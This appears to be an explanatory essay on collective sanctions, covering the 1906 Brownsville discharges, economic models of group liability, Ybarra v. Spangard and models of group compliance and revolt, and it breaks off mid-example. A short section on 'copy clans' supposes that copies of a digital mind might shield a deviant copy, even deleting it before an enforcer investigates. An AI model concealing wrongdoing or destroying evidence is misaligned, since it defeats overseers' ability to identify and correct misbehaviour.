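# Collective Sanctions as Deterrence: Mutual Monitoring and Over-Exclusion, from Human Groups to Copy Clans

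## What collective sanctions are and how they are meant to deter

A collective sanction is a penalty on a whole group, including members who did nothing wrong, because one member did wrong. Under the alternative, individual liability, the authorities punish only the person they find to be the wrongdoer. Modern criminal courts rely almost entirely on individual liability, but collective sanctions are very old and still in use. The Code of Hammurabi let the victim of an unsolved robbery claim compensation from the city where it happened. Old English law made villagers pay for a robbery if they failed to identify the robber. Teachers still punish a whole class for one prank, and courts make employers pay for harm that their employees cause. Miceli (2013) collects these examples in *Collective Responsibility* and finds that the main modern justification is monitoring, since members of a group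 can often see and restrain each other where victims and police cannot.

### The Brownsville affair

The U.S. Army tried collective sanctions in 1906, and the U.S. Senate's *The Brownsville Affray* (1908) reprints the Army's reasons. Near midnight on 13 August, armed men fired into houses, hotels and a saloon in Brownsville, Texas, killing a bartender, Frank Natus, and wounding a police lieutenant, who lost an arm. Witnesses blamed soldiers from neighboring Fort Brown, where three companies of the 25th Infantry, a Black regiment under white officers, were stationed. A county grand jury indicted none of the suspects. Army investigators still concluded that between seven and twenty soldiers had done the shooting, though they could not name any of them.

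In October the War Department sent its inspector general, Ernest Garlington, to get the names. He carried an ultimatum from President Theodore Roosevelt. Unless men who knew something came forward, the Army would discharge every man in the three companies "without honor" and bar them all for life from the Army, the Navy and civilian jobs in the federal government. Garlington questioned long-serving men one by one and learned nothing. He then paraded the battalion, read out the ultimatum and gave the men until nine the next morning. He kept the deadline short because he thought that with more time the men might take the threat for a bluff. One soldier, First Sergeant Mingo Sanders, came to see him. Sanders, who had served twenty-six years, said that he knew nothing and asked that the Army spare him.

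Garlington wanted the men to name the guilty, and he believed that only self-interest would make them do it. He attributed their silence to "the secretive nature of the race". He also wanted the penalty to teach sergeants and corporals throughout the Army that they had to know their men, notice the first signs of trouble and report it. In his report he conceded that the penalty would fall on men with no direct knowledge of who fired, but he argued that the battalion appeared to be standing together to protect the guilty, and "therefore they should stand together when the penalty falls".

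Roosevelt approved the recommendation on 5 November, the eve of the congressional elections. According to the online history *The Brownsville Affair*, he made the order public only after the polls had closed, when Black voters had already helped his party keep Congress. The Army then discharged 167 men "without honor", with no court-martial or hearing. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Brownsville Affair* explains that discharge without honor was an administrative category, whereas a dishonorable discharge required a court-martial.

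In a message to the Senate that December, Roosevelt denied that he had punished anyone, arguing that he had ended enlistment contracts he had the power to end. He said he had the least sympathy for the longest-serving soldiers, because the Army relied on them to prevent mutiny and murder. Collective sanctions rest on the same premise, called the insider advantage, that group members know more about a potential offender, or have more power over one, than an outside enforcer does. Roosevelt also listed precedents, including an 1862 case in which Ulysses Grant charged an Illinois regiment $1,240, taken from the pay of both officers and men, after some of its members robbed a store and the rest failed to find the thieves.

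Who fired is still an open question more than a century later, as History News Network notes, so it is unclear whether anyone in the battalion had something to tell. Nine of the thirteen senators who reported on the case in 1908 held that soldiers had done the shooting and that others must have known. The other four found the testimony too contradictory to prove either claim, and two of them thought its weight showed that no soldier took part. The battalion's white officers, who had at first suspected their own men, testified that they no longer did. According to *The Brownsville Affair*, Garlington later admitted that he could not think how else an innocent regiment could have responded. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a collective threat to extract information, because a group hiding an offender and a group with none to hide give the same answer.

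Roosevelt gradually backed down. In January 1907 he withdrew the ban on civilian employment, which he now thought legally invalid. In December 1908 he asked Congress to let the War Department take back men who told what they knew (The American Presidency Project, *Special Message*, 1908). He still held that soldiers were guilty, but he now supposed the worst of them had frightened the others into silence. If he was right, the threat from fellow soldiers had outweighed the Army's threat of punishment. The Army eventually found 14 of the 167 eligible to re-enlist.

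The rest waited until 1972, when the Secretary of the Army, Robert Froehlke, made their discharges honorable and called mass punishment a "gross injustice" that had been contrary to Army policy for decades. The Michigan Daily's *The Brownsville Affray* (1972) reported that the change brought no back pay and that the Army believed this to be the only documented case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Roosevelt's list. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minneapolis shoeshiner Dorsie Willis waited 66 years for Army apology* (2021) recounts that Willis, by then a shoeshiner in Minneapolis, received his discharge and an apology on 11 February 1973, when he was 87. Congress later granted him $25,000.

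### Expected penalties

Since Gary Becker published the standard model in 1968, economists have treated a would-be offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

In a warehouse with ten workers, one could steal goods worth $100. The owner catches a thief one time in ten and fines him $500. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $500 = $50, so theft pays. Under individual liability, the owner has to raise the expected penalty above $100, either by fining more than $1,000 or by catching more than one thief in five. Becker advised raising the penalty as far as possible and saving on detection. Miceli observes that real legal systems rarely do this, partly because people want penalties in proportion to offences. Fines also have a practical ceiling, since a fine larger than the thief's savings adds no deterrence.

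Now suppose that the owner always notices missing stock but rarely knows who took it. She announces that each of the ten workers will pay $150 whenever goods disappear. The thief is certain to pay, so stealing leaves him $50 worse off. A fine less than a third as large is now enough to deter him, and nobody has to identify him. But if someone steals anyway, in anger or by miscalculation, the owner collects $1,500, of which $1,350 comes from workers who took nothing.

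The threat also gives those nine people a motive to prevent theft. A worker who thinks there is a 50% chance of a theft this month stands to lose $75 on average, so he has reason to spend up to that much effort on watching his colleagues or talking one of them out of stealing. If the owner promises to drop the fines once somebody names the thief, each worker also has a reason to speak up after a theft. Miceli describes members in this position as surrogate enforcers who do the work the central authority would otherwise pay for. How well this part of the scheme works depends on the turnover probability, the chance that a threatened group hands over the true offender. That probability can be low even when the penalty is heavy, as at Fort Reno, where nobody gave Garlington a name.

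The example depends on the thief being one of the ten. Miceli's model has a similar condition, because he defines the target as the smallest group to which the offender certainly belongs. If the thief were an outside burglar, the owner would fine ten innocent people and the burglar would lose nothing. The senators who defended the Brownsville soldiers were in effect denying that Roosevelt had met this condition. If they were right, the threat could not have led the men to name a real offender, however long they had to think.

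### Guilt, usefulness and the innocent

People punish groups for two different reasons, and the Brownsville documents mix them. One is the belief that the group itself is guilty. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called the notion "barbarous" because he held that only individuals bear moral responsibility, and R. S. Downie, who argued that collectives make no moral choices and so cannot have moral faults. David Cooper took the opposite view, pointing out that people do blame clubs and nations, and that such blame does not reduce to blame of particular members, since a club survives while its membership changes. More recently, Koons (2026), in *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, argues that groups can be responsible for what they do and uses this to make a case for war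 as punishment.

The other reason is forward-looking and requires no view about guilt. *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, who holds that an authority might punish members simply because they are well placed to "identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" and will do so under threat. Deterrence by collective sanction rests on this reason alone, so it depends on what members know, what they can do to each other and how they react to a threat, not on whether a battalion can be guilty.

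Garlington's remark about standing together accuses each man of a fault of his own, keeping silent, so it belongs to neither camp. Miceli finds the same idea in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case in which the court let a patient sue everyone who had treated him during an operation after none of them would testify about who had injured him. On this view, harboring the guilty party is itself a kind of guilt. That may be fair to a surgical team, whose members presumably knew who was responsible, but it does not apply to a soldier who was asleep at the time.

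The moral objection applies fully to that soldier. An authority that punishes someone it believes innocent in order to change other people's behavior uses him as a means. The same article quotes Fletcher, a Columbia law professor, against Levinson. Fletcher grants that a tribe may have a duty to help the government, but denies that this permits the government to coerce it with threats of mass destruction. He adds that even real collective guilt would not justify collective punishment.

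Four of the nine senators in the Brownsville majority gave the consequentialist reply, which judges a policy by its results. They wrote that discipline comes first in an army, so sometimes "honest and guiltless men must be subjected to injustice" to stop vicious men from ruining it. A fuller version of the reply compares collective sanctions with ordinary courts, which also punish innocent people, though by mistake. Society accepts this because the alternative is to punish nobody. If a collective threat prevents enough harm, and if a threat that works never has to be carried out, the total suffering of innocents might even fall.

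The comparison with mistaken convictions is weaker than it looks, because a court that convicts the wrong man thinks he is guilty and would free him if it knew better, while Garlington knew that some of the men he recommended for discharge had nothing to tell. The reply also works only if the punishment had a benefit that outweighed the harm to innocent men. The threat at Brownsville yielded no names, so the only possible benefit left was the lesson to the rest of the Army, and Roosevelt offered no evidence that the Army had learned it.

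The four senators later proposed a bill to restore the rights of the innocent men. This was decent of them, but it is hard to spare the innocent afterwards and keep the threat effective, because soldiers who expect Congress to rescue them have less reason to speak when the next ultimatum comes.

Dillbary and Miceli (2023) set out to explain the logic of group punishment, not to recommend it, and they conclude that the enforcers who use it often act from self-interest and bigotry. Roosevelt insisted that he would have treated white soldiers the same way, but Garlington's theory of why the men kept quiet makes that hard to believe, at least of the investigation. Dillbary and Miceli also complain in *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* that writers in the small literature on collective liability praise its power to make people monitor and inform on one another, and with few exceptions ignore its costs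 and side effects.

### Three ways to fail

Some of those costs come from how groups respond to the threat. Over-deterrence is precaution or abstention that does more harm than it prevents, as when the warehouse workers refuse to handle valuable stock at all because they fear the fine. Over-exclusion is expelling or refusing to admit people when society would be better off if the group kept and monitored them, as when the workers drive out a colleague with an old conviction, who then steals somewhere nobody is watching. Concealment is when a group hides an offence or an offender from the enforcer, which is what Roosevelt believed had happened in Brownsville.

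### Minds that can be copied

The same questions arise for digital minds, meaning minds that run as software. Whoever holds the software could start a thousand copies with the same memories, skills and aims. A copy clan is the set of all running copies that descend from one digital mind. Divergence is the growing difference between these copies as each has its own experiences after the split. A deviant copy is one that breaks rules that the rest of its clan keeps, or that outsiders expect the clan to keep. An enforcer may find it as hard to identify the copy responsible as Garlington found it to identify a soldier, and would then be similarly tempted to penalize them all. Copies might know much more about each other than soldiers in a barracks do, and they might also be able to delete the offender before an enforcer investigates.

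## The economic models: when punishing insiders beats finding the offender

An enforcer who knows that someone in a group broke a rule, but not who, can investigate or penalize everyone. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, worked out when each choice is better, a question they believed economists had not yet studied systematically. Their main result is that investigating is better if the aim is deterrence and the enforcer can pay for detective work. This result is most likely to reverse if the group might hand over the offender, a possibility they treated only briefly, as an extension.

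### The model

One member of a group of n people has committed an offence, and the enforcer knows that one of the n did it but not which one. Under individual liability, the enforcer investigates and fines one suspect, who is the offender with probability p. Raising p costs more money in a larger group, and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. Under a collective sanction, the enforcer skips the investigation and fines all n people the same amount. The offender is then certain to pay, and so are the n − 1 people who did nothing.

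The main objection to collective sanctions is that they fine innocent people, so Miceli and Segerson include this harm in their model. They write σ (sigma) for the social cost of each dollar an innocent person pays. If σ is 0.5, taking $100 from an innocent person does $50 worth of harm, and if σ is 0, it does none.

Here p is the probability that the person punished is the offender. In Becker's model, a failed investigation ends with nobody punished, but Miceli and Segerson's enforcer always punishes somebody, so when p is 0.3 there is a 70% chance that an innocent person is punished. Dillbary and Miceli defend the same definition by arguing that some doubt about guilt remains in every real case. But real police also leave many cases unsolved, which the model omits, so it makes individual liability look harder on innocent people than it usually is.

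### If the aim is a fair penalty

Some enforcers want only to give the offender what he deserves. The offence has happened, so it is too late to deter it, and the right fine is one in proportion to the wrong. Miceli and Segerson write B(F) for the benefit to society of fining the true offender an amount F. The benefit rises until the fine reaches the deserved level and falls beyond it. The value of individual liability is then

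p × B(F) − (1 − p) × σF − the cost of detection,

and the value of a collective sanction is

B(F) − (n − 1) × σF.

An enforcer with no evidence can only pick a suspect at random, so detection costs nothing and p is 1/n. On average, fining one member at random brings 1/n of the benefit of fining everyone and does 1/n of the harm. If it does any good on balance, fining the whole group does n times as much.

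Suppose the group has ten members, σ is 0.05 and B(F) is F − F²/200, which peaks at a deserved fine of 100. The best collective fine is only 55, because nine innocent people pay it too. Its net value is about 15, against 1.5 for the lottery. An investigation with an even chance of finding the offender would justify a fine of 95 and be worth about 22.6 before its own cost. The enforcer should therefore investigate if that costs less than about 7.4, and otherwise fine all ten.

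Miceli and Segerson think this explains why collective sanctions were common in ancient societies, which wanted revenge in proportion to the offence and had no police to find the offender. The lottery does better when each additional punishment costs more than the last. Miceli gives the example of decimation, the Roman practice of executing one soldier in ten from a unit. The army would have lost too many men if it had executed the whole unit.

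### If the aim is deterrence

To deter offences, an enforcer has to announce the policy in advance and keep to it. Under individual liability a potential offender expects to lose p times the fine, but under a collective sanction he is sure to pay the whole fine. The social loss from each offence that still happens is the harm to the victim, minus the offender's gain, plus σ for every dollar that innocent people pay.

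With ten people and no evidence about who is guilty, the offender expects to lose 20 under a collective fine of 20 each. A lottery that fines one randomly chosen member 200 creates the same expected loss, because the offender has a one in ten chance of being chosen. The nine innocent members pay 180 in total under the collective fine. They also pay 180 on average under the lottery, which has a 90% chance of fining one of them 200. The two policies deter equally and hurt innocent people equally, so Miceli and Segerson conclude that they are equally good.

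If the enforcer pays for detective work that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, a fine of 67 is enough to make the offender expect to lose 20, and innocent people together pay only about 47 on average, down from 180. Evidence can't improve the collective sanction in this way, because the enforcer fines everyone whatever the evidence shows. In the general proof, a lottery counts as an investigation on which the enforcer spends nothing. The lottery and the collective fine are equally good, so if spending something on investigation improves on the lottery, it also improves on the collective fine.

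Miceli and Segerson found that a collective sanction is worse for deterrence and better for fairness than a lottery fine on one person. This surprised them, because a collective sanction reaches more people, more of them innocent, and so might be expected to deter better and be less fair. The results depend on how high the enforcer may set the fine on one person. An enforcer who cares only about deterrence can multiply the lottery fine by ten to make up for the low odds, but one who cares about proportion cannot.

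Their conclusion about deterrence therefore depends on the enforcer being able to fine one person a very large sum, which often nobody in the group could pay. To analyze this limit, Dillbary and Miceli imagine a protest of 200 people in which one person does $500 of damage to a shop. If everyone is rich, the enforcer can fine all 200 people $500 each, fine 50 of them at random $2,000 each, or fine one of them $100,000. Each protester expects to lose $500 in every case. But if the poorest protester has only $2,000, the enforcer has to fine at least 50 people, and if he has only $400, the enforcer has to fine all 200 and still deters too little. According to Dillbary and Miceli, the jurist Richard Posner similarly explained that early societies held kin groups liable because they could then impose fines that no single member could have paid.

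Prison changes the calculation because the state pays for every day of it. Dillbary and Miceli compare jailing 50 suspects for one day with jailing the 25 likeliest for two days. Both take 50 days of prison. If there is a 50% chance that the offender is among the 50, there is a more than 25% chance that he is among the 25, because the enforcer has dropped the least likely suspects. Two days at more than 25% is a bigger expected penalty than one day at 50%. So the enforcer should keep shortening the list and lengthening the sentence until one suspect is left or the sentence reaches the legal limit. Dillbary and Miceli reach the same result for fines when punishing innocent people harms society. In both cases the enforcer should punish more than one person only if the law or the offender's means cap the penalty.

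The offender's attitude to risk matters too. A cautious person fears a 30% chance of losing 100 more than a certain loss of 30, so individual liability deters him better. Group liability works better on someone who prefers risk, and Miceli and Segerson note that people sometimes describe criminals that way.

### The chance that the group gives him up

So far the members have done nothing but pay. If they know who the offender is, the threat of a fine may persuade them to name him, and Miceli and Segerson represent this with the turnover probability, q. They assume for the moment that the group hands over the right person with evidence to prove it. He then pays a fine that suits a known offender, and nobody else pays. If the group says nothing, everyone pays the collective fine. The offender's expected fine is

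q × (fine on a surrendered offender) + (1 − q) × (collective fine),

and the innocent members pay (1 − q) × (n − 1) × (collective fine) on average.

Suppose a group has ten members, a surrendered offender pays 100, and each member of a silent group pays 20. If q is 0.6, the offender expects to pay 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. The nine others together expect to pay 0.4 × 9 × 20 = 72. The table compares these results with those for other values of q and for two investigations that end in a fine of 100.

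| Policy | Offender expects to pay | Innocent people pay, per offence |
|---|---|---|
| Collective, q = 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Collective, q = 0.3 | 44 | 126 |
| Collective, q = 0.6 | 68 | 72 |
| Collective, q = 0.9 | 92 | 18 |
| Individual, p = 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| Individual, p = 0.68 | 68 | 32 |

With q at 0.6, the offender's expected penalty is more than twice as high under the collective sanction as under the weaker investigation, and innocent people lose almost the same amount. But the last column shows losses per offence, and a policy that deters better leads to fewer offences. If potential gains are spread evenly between 0 and 100, 32% of potential offences are still worth committing under the collective sanction, compared with 70% under the weaker investigation. For each potential offence, innocent people therefore lose about 23 on average under the collective sanction and 49 under the investigation.

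The investigation in the last row deters as well as the collective sanction with q at 0.6, and it takes less than half as much from innocent people. Informants in the group therefore save the enforcer the cost of raising p from 0.3 to 0.68. That might be cheap in a fraud with a paper trail but impossible in a close-knit village where nobody talks to the police. Miceli and Segerson reach the same conclusion in general terms. They find that a good enough investigation is still better than collective punishment, but it has to be more accurate than it would if the group never talked.

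These models do not derive q from a theory of how groups decide. Miceli and Segerson only assume that it rises with the size of the threat. Miceli later found that group size affects q in two opposing ways. In a large group, an offender can hide from the other members, and each of them can leave finding him to someone else. In a small group, members know more but are often loyal to each other. His example is a college fraternity, whose members would be unlikely to report one of their own for a prank. Miceli concludes that the threat is most likely to make a group name the offender when the group is of moderate size and does not last long enough for strong loyalties to form. On this view, the battalion at Fort Brown was a poor choice of target, since soldiers like Mingo Sanders had served for decades.

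Miceli also cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that collective responsibility works best in groups with high solidarity, because the members share each other's losses. Miceli replies that solidarity may help members restrain each other before an offence but makes them less willing to hand anyone over afterwards. If both are right, an enforcer who wants to prevent offences should choose a different kind of group from one who wants members to identify offenders.

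### Members may surrender the wrong person

The table assumes that the group always names the right person, but the threat gives members a reason to name anyone whom the enforcer will accept. Miceli and Segerson acknowledge this problem and say that, without independent evidence, the result may be no different from picking someone at random.

An enforcer who accepts the names a group surrenders can deter less than one who ignores them and fines everyone. Suppose the group surrenders somebody 60% of the time but picks him by lot, so the chance that he is the offender is one in ten. The offender then expects to pay 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, compared with 20 if the group never named anyone. With these fines, the group has to be right more than one time in five before its names add any deterrence.

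A real group is unlikely to draw lots. The offender takes part in the discussion and has the most to gain from blaming someone else. If he is powerful or well liked, the others may prefer to surrender someone who is neither. If they never surrender the real offender, his expected fine falls to 8, and innocent people pay 132 per offence.

An enforcer can guard against this by demanding proof. But members often know things they cannot prove, so q falls to the chance that somebody knows, can prove it and is willing to do so. The need for a threat also becomes less clear, since a reward might bring the same evidence without punishing anyone. Evidence given under threat may also be dishonest. Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, argues that collective liability can lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie or agree on a false story.

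### Ybarra v. Spangard

The best-known legal attempt to make insiders talk began in 1939, when Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed at a California hospital. He testified that before he lost consciousness, the anesthetist laid him against two hard objects near his shoulders. He woke the next morning with a sharp pain between his neck and right shoulder, and later his arm became partly paralyzed and the muscles around the shoulder wasted away. He sued the doctors and nurses involved, and the trial court threw out his case. The defendants argued that he was trying to hold them liable "en masse" without showing which of them had injured him, or with what.

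The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1944. Chief Justice Gibson, in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, relied on a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from the nature of the accident. Normally a plaintiff must show that the defendant alone controlled whatever caused the harm. Gibson relaxed this requirement because the rule was meant to help people whose opponents held the evidence, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a man who had been unconscious to say who had hurt him. Everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body or the equipment would have to explain what they did.

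The ruling is narrower than fining a group because one member did wrong. Gibson pointed out that each defendant had his own duty to protect the patient, and he expected that a trial might clear some of them. He also limited the ruling to unusual injuries that patients receive while unconscious during treatment. Still, it rests on the insider advantage, and it tested whether pressure would bring out what insiders knew. The pressure doesn't seem to have done so. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), a second trial, held without a jury, ended in a judgment against all the defendants.

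Pressure of this kind may fail because of the financial incentives. Suppose five people were in the operating room and the patient's loss is $500. If they share the damages, each pays $100. The one who caused the injury pays $100 if he says nothing and $500 if he confesses, so he is better off saying nothing. Each of the others can save $100 by naming him, which may not be worth a quarrel with a colleague.

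Levmore (1995), in *Gomorrah to Ybarra and More*, proposed a different rule, which he called overextraction. As Miceli describes it, the court would threaten each person in the room with damages of, say, $600 unless it learned who was responsible. The guilty person could then save $100 by confessing and paying the $500, and the others would have six times as much reason to name him as under the sharing rule.

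If nobody speaks, however, the court must collect $3,000 for a loss of $500, and at least $2,400 of it comes from people who did nothing wrong. Levmore acknowledged that the guilty person might expect the court to back down and so have no reason to confess. Miceli and Segerson add that a heavier threat probably raises the risk that the others will accuse the wrong person.

The five could also defeat the rule by agreement. One of them, guilty or not, confesses and pays $500, and the other four each give him $100. Each has then paid $100, the same as under the sharing rule, and the court has a confession that may be false and that it can't check. This works only when the penalty is money, because the others can't serve part of his prison sentence.

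In *Maryland v. Pringle*, a case that Dillbary and Miceli discuss, a threat did lead to the offender. A police officer stopped a car with three people in it and found drugs and a roll of cash. He said he would arrest all three unless one of them admitted owning the drugs. Nobody spoke, so he arrested them all. Later that day Pringle confessed and said the other two had known nothing, and the police released them. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Pringle's arrest was lawful.

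If Pringle told the truth, only he, the offender, had any information to offer, so the threat to the other two could not have worked as Levmore intended. Miceli and Segerson see no general advantage in using collective sanctions to draw out confessions, since an enforcer can also offer leniency to a lone suspect. They make an exception for offenders who suffer when others are punished in their place, as in a family. The same may be true among friends in a car, though Pringle may have had other reasons to confess.

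### Watching each other beforehand

In the models so far, members can act only after the offence. The more common defence of collective sanctions is that members will prevent offences. Economists have studied this mostly in settings whose main purpose is not punishment.

Dillbary and Miceli summarize a 1990 paper by the economist Hal Varian on lending in poor countries. A bank cannot tell which villagers are good borrowers or how they use the money, but their neighbors can. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh therefore asked villagers to form small groups in which members must cover the debt of anyone who stops paying. The villagers choose their partners, so they can use what they know before the bank lends, and afterwards they have a reason to monitor each other.

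This is a favorable case for group liability because, unlike in Miceli and Segerson's problem, everybody can see who has not paid. The group doesn't have to identify a culprit and can't blame the wrong person. The members also agreed to the arrangement in return for a loan, whereas the soldiers at Fort Brown had not agreed to answer for one another or chosen who served with them.

Levinson applies an argument close to Varian's to the law in general. Miceli reports his view that authorities should put pressure on whoever can best control wrongdoers. Levinson also suggests, according to Miceli, that an employer's liability for an employee is a collective sanction on a group of two, joined by a contract. People rarely object to this liability, partly because the employer can choose whom to hire, give instructions and dismiss people, and partly because the victim usually wants compensation more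 than anyone's punishment. But a company that must pay for the crimes it discovers may prefer not to look for them.

Members may also monitor each other too little. In the ten-person example with q at zero, a member who talks someone out of an offence saves himself 20 and the other eight innocent members a total of 160. He makes all the effort for one ninth of the benefit, so he will often leave the job to somebody else. The problem is worse when members share a fixed bill. As Dillbary and Miceli explain, damages in a civil case cannot exceed the harm, so each person's share shrinks as the group grows. Five people sharing $500 have $100 each at stake, and fifty have $10. Criminal penalties do not shrink, because every member serves a full sentence. Dillbary, who concentrated on civil cases, concludes that collective liability can weaken people's reasons to monitor each other and take precautions.

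The law professors Cooter and Porat propose a rule for polluters that avoids the shrinking share. Each participant would pay for all of the excessive harm, which is the amount by which total harm exceeds the best achievable level. Suppose the best achievable level for ten factories on a river is $100 of damage, and they do $130. Each would pay $30. A factory that caused the whole excess pays for all of it, as it would if it were alone on the river, and the regulator only has to measure the total pollution in the river. Nobody pays if all ten keep to their limits, but if one factory causes $30 of excess harm, the regulator collects $300, so the rule is as harsh on careful neighbors as Levmore's rule is on careful surgeons.

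### Who sets the price of punishing the innocent

All of these calculations depend on σ, and the enforcer decides what it is. Miceli shows that if σ is zero, a collective sanction beats individual liability however good the investigation is, since it always reaches the offender and costs nothing to run. He illustrates this with Herod's killing of the infants around Bethlehem. Herod wanted one child dead and did not care about the others. (In the story he missed that child, because the family had left.)

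Dillbary and Miceli argue that modern enforcers often behave as if σ were close to zero. The officer in the Pringle case could have held the three people while an expert checked the drugs and cash for fingerprints. That would have taken a long time in the early hours of the morning, and arresting everyone was easier for him because he did not bear the burden of the arrests. In 2017 police arrested more than 200 people at protests during Donald Trump's inauguration, although only a handful had broken windows. Most of the prosecutions failed, and prosecutors had dropped the remaining charges by 2018, but the defendants had already suffered heavy financial losses and stress, which a count of convictions would not include.

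Prejudice has the same effect on the calculation as convenience. An enforcer who does not care what happens to a minority will see little harm in sanctioning it collectively. Dillbary and Miceli think this is how some policing by race and neighborhood persists, and they note that the U.S. Supreme Court has treated the officer's real motive as irrelevant. Anyone who uses these models to justify a collective sanction should therefore ask who estimated the harm to the innocent, and whether that person would have accepted the same estimate for their own family.

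### When a collective sanction wins

Suppose that a person found guilty pays F under either system and that each member of a silent group pays G. The collective sanction deters at least as well as individual liability if

qF + (1 − q)G ≥ pF,

and it takes no more from innocent people per offence if

(1 − q)(n − 1)G ≤ (1 − p)F.

If both conditions hold, the collective sanction is better even without counting the money saved on detection. In the ten-person example, with an investigator who is right three times in ten, the first condition requires a q of at least 0.125 and the second a q of at least 0.61. So the collective sanction deters as well as the investigator does if the group surrenders one offender in eight, but the group has to surrender more than six in ten to leave innocent people no worse off after each offence. Between these two thresholds, the choice depends on σ, the cost of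 investigating and how many offences the stronger deterrent prevents. If the investigator is right nine times in ten, the group has to surrender the offender more than 94% of the time to meet both conditions.

These thresholds are hard to reach. They require offences that outsiders can hardly investigate but members can see and prove, perhaps in an operating room or a ship's crew. The enforcer must also be sure that the offender belongs to the group and check the names the group gives. The case for a collective sanction is stronger where people are too poor to pay large fines, since the enforcer cannot make up for weak detection by fining one person more. It is also stronger where the payment compensates a victim and the members accepted the risk in advance, as Grameen's borrowers did, because a small σ is then justified.

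The enforcer also has to carry out the threat when it fails, or the next group won't believe it, so q has to be high from the beginning. Raising the fine may not help. Miceli and Segerson assume that a heavier threat makes a group more likely to surrender the offender, but they give no evidence. Miceli mentions two reasons to doubt this. Economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen suggested that collective penalties could turn gang members against the police and make them less cooperative, and some people argue that harsh sanctions on countries that harbor terrorists lead to more terrorism. If a heavier threat leads to revolt, q falls as the fine rises, so innocent members face a larger fine while the offender is less likely to be found.

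## The sociological models: compliance, hyper-compliance or revolt

Kevin Corcoran, a former Marine, described squad punishment in a letter to the economics blog EconLog. When a lance corporal gets into trouble for underage drinking, the gunnery sergeant will often punish the offender's entire squad or platoon, on the theory that the others will resent him and watch him closely from then on. Corcoran left the Marines believing that collective punishment rarely works. The economic models do little to explain why he might be right, because the group members in them mostly bear the penalty or hand over the offender with a probability that the economist has chosen. In articles published in 1988 and 1990, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn asked what the members themselves would choose to do.

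Heckathorn began with each member's stake in how the others behave, which he called a regulatory interest. A soldier has such an interest if he is fined when the man in the next bunk drinks. Members can act on it by pressing each other to obey, which is compliance. They can also leave each other alone, break the rule when it suits them and accept the penalties, which is passivity. Or they can resist the enforcer together, which is revolt. Heckathorn concluded that a collective sanction is stable only if members prefer compliance to both passivity and revolt, and that this preference depends on the group's size and cohesion, among other things.

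### The cost of each choice

A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows where the choices change. A squad of ten is under a drinking ban. Drinking is worth $30 a month to each man, so obeying costs him c = $30 a month. The sergeant notices one offence in five and then fines every member of the squad $100, so each offence costs every member L = 0.2 × 100 = $20 on average. For a man who watches his comrades and nags them to stay sober, the effort and bad feeling are equivalent to losing k = $5 a month. One offence happens every second month whatever the squad does, perhaps because a visitor leaves a bottle behind.

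Each choice has a monthly cost per man, compared with life without the ban:

- passivity costs 10.5 × L = $210, because ten men drink and the sergeant also charges them for the visitor's bottle
- compliance costs c + k + 0.5 × L = $45.

Every man is far better off if all ten obey, but no man would obey out of self-interest alone, since drinking is worth $30 to him and adds only $20 to his expected fines. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever L is less than c and c is less than 10 × L. The sergeant created it, since without his fines the men would have had no reason to care who drank. If he raised the fine above $150, L would exceed $30 and each man would obey for his own sake.

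### When a member will restrain another

A man who drinks comes out $10 ahead (c − L), so his comrades' disapproval has to cost him at least that much. Suppose that it takes pressure from all nine of them, and that each does a ninth of the work. Each man presses nine others, so he prevents one offence a month on average. This saves him L and costs him k, and he will do it if L is greater than k. More generally, if his pressure prevents v offences, he will restrain others when

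v × L > k.

The squad therefore polices itself once the fine passes $25. If the fine is $20, L is only $4, so a man would have to spend $5 to save $4, and he doesn't. All ten drink and each loses $42 a month, although mutual control would have cost each only $37.

The cost of obeying, c, is not in this condition but affects it indirectly. If drinking were worth $60, the men would need much harsher disapproval to stop each other, so the same effort would prevent fewer offences and v would fall. Group size can move v either way. A bigger group makes pressure more worthwhile if one remark over dinner reaches everybody, but not if a man has to watch each comrade separately.

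Some people may respond by withdrawing altogether. *Norms and Sanctions as a Basis for Promoting Cybersecurity Practices* (2020) describes a game in which players passed on twice as many rounds under group sanctions as under individual ones.

### When revolt costs less than obedience

To revolt, the squad might refuse to pay, complain to the commander as a body or make the sergeant's life miserable. Suppose that this costs each man R = $30 in effort and risk, and that it succeeds with probability w = 0.4. If it succeeds, the ban ends. If it fails, the men go back to obeying and watching each other. The expected cost of revolt is then

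R + (1 − w) × (c + k + 0.5 × L),

and this is less than the cost of obedience when

R < w × (c + k + 0.5 × L).

With a fine of $100, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 45 = $18, so the squad obeys. With a fine of $400, it is 0.4 × 75 = $30, and above that the men are better off revolting against the sergeant, even though the heavier penalty had made them watch each other.

The fine affects this condition only through offences the men can't prevent. A squad that could stop every offence would never pay a fine, and wouldn't care how large it was. Revolt is therefore most attractive to a group the enforcer holds responsible for things it doesn't control. A wrongly accused group is the extreme case, because no amount of mutual control would spare it the penalty.

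Larger groups are more prone to revolt for the same reason. If the sergeant's superior applied the $100 fine to a company of 100 men, with ten times as many visitors and accidents, obedience would cost each man 30 + 5 + 5 × 20 = $135. Revolt would pay if R were below $54, so the company would revolt under a fine that would have made ten separate squads obey. An enforcer who wants obedience should therefore keep the target small, even if the same officer commands all of the men. A large group may find it harder to organize a revolt, which would raise R, but it may also have a better chance of winning.

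Revolt has its own free-rider problem, since each man would like the others to confront the sergeant while he stays in his bunk. To revolt, the squad has to press reluctant members to join in and keep quiet, with the same nagging and shunning it would otherwise use to enforce the ban.

### Hyper-compliance

Suppose the men are close friends who care a lot about each other's good opinion, so a disappointed look is enough. Pressing the others now costs each man only $1 a month. The sergeant sets a mild fine of $10, so L is $2.

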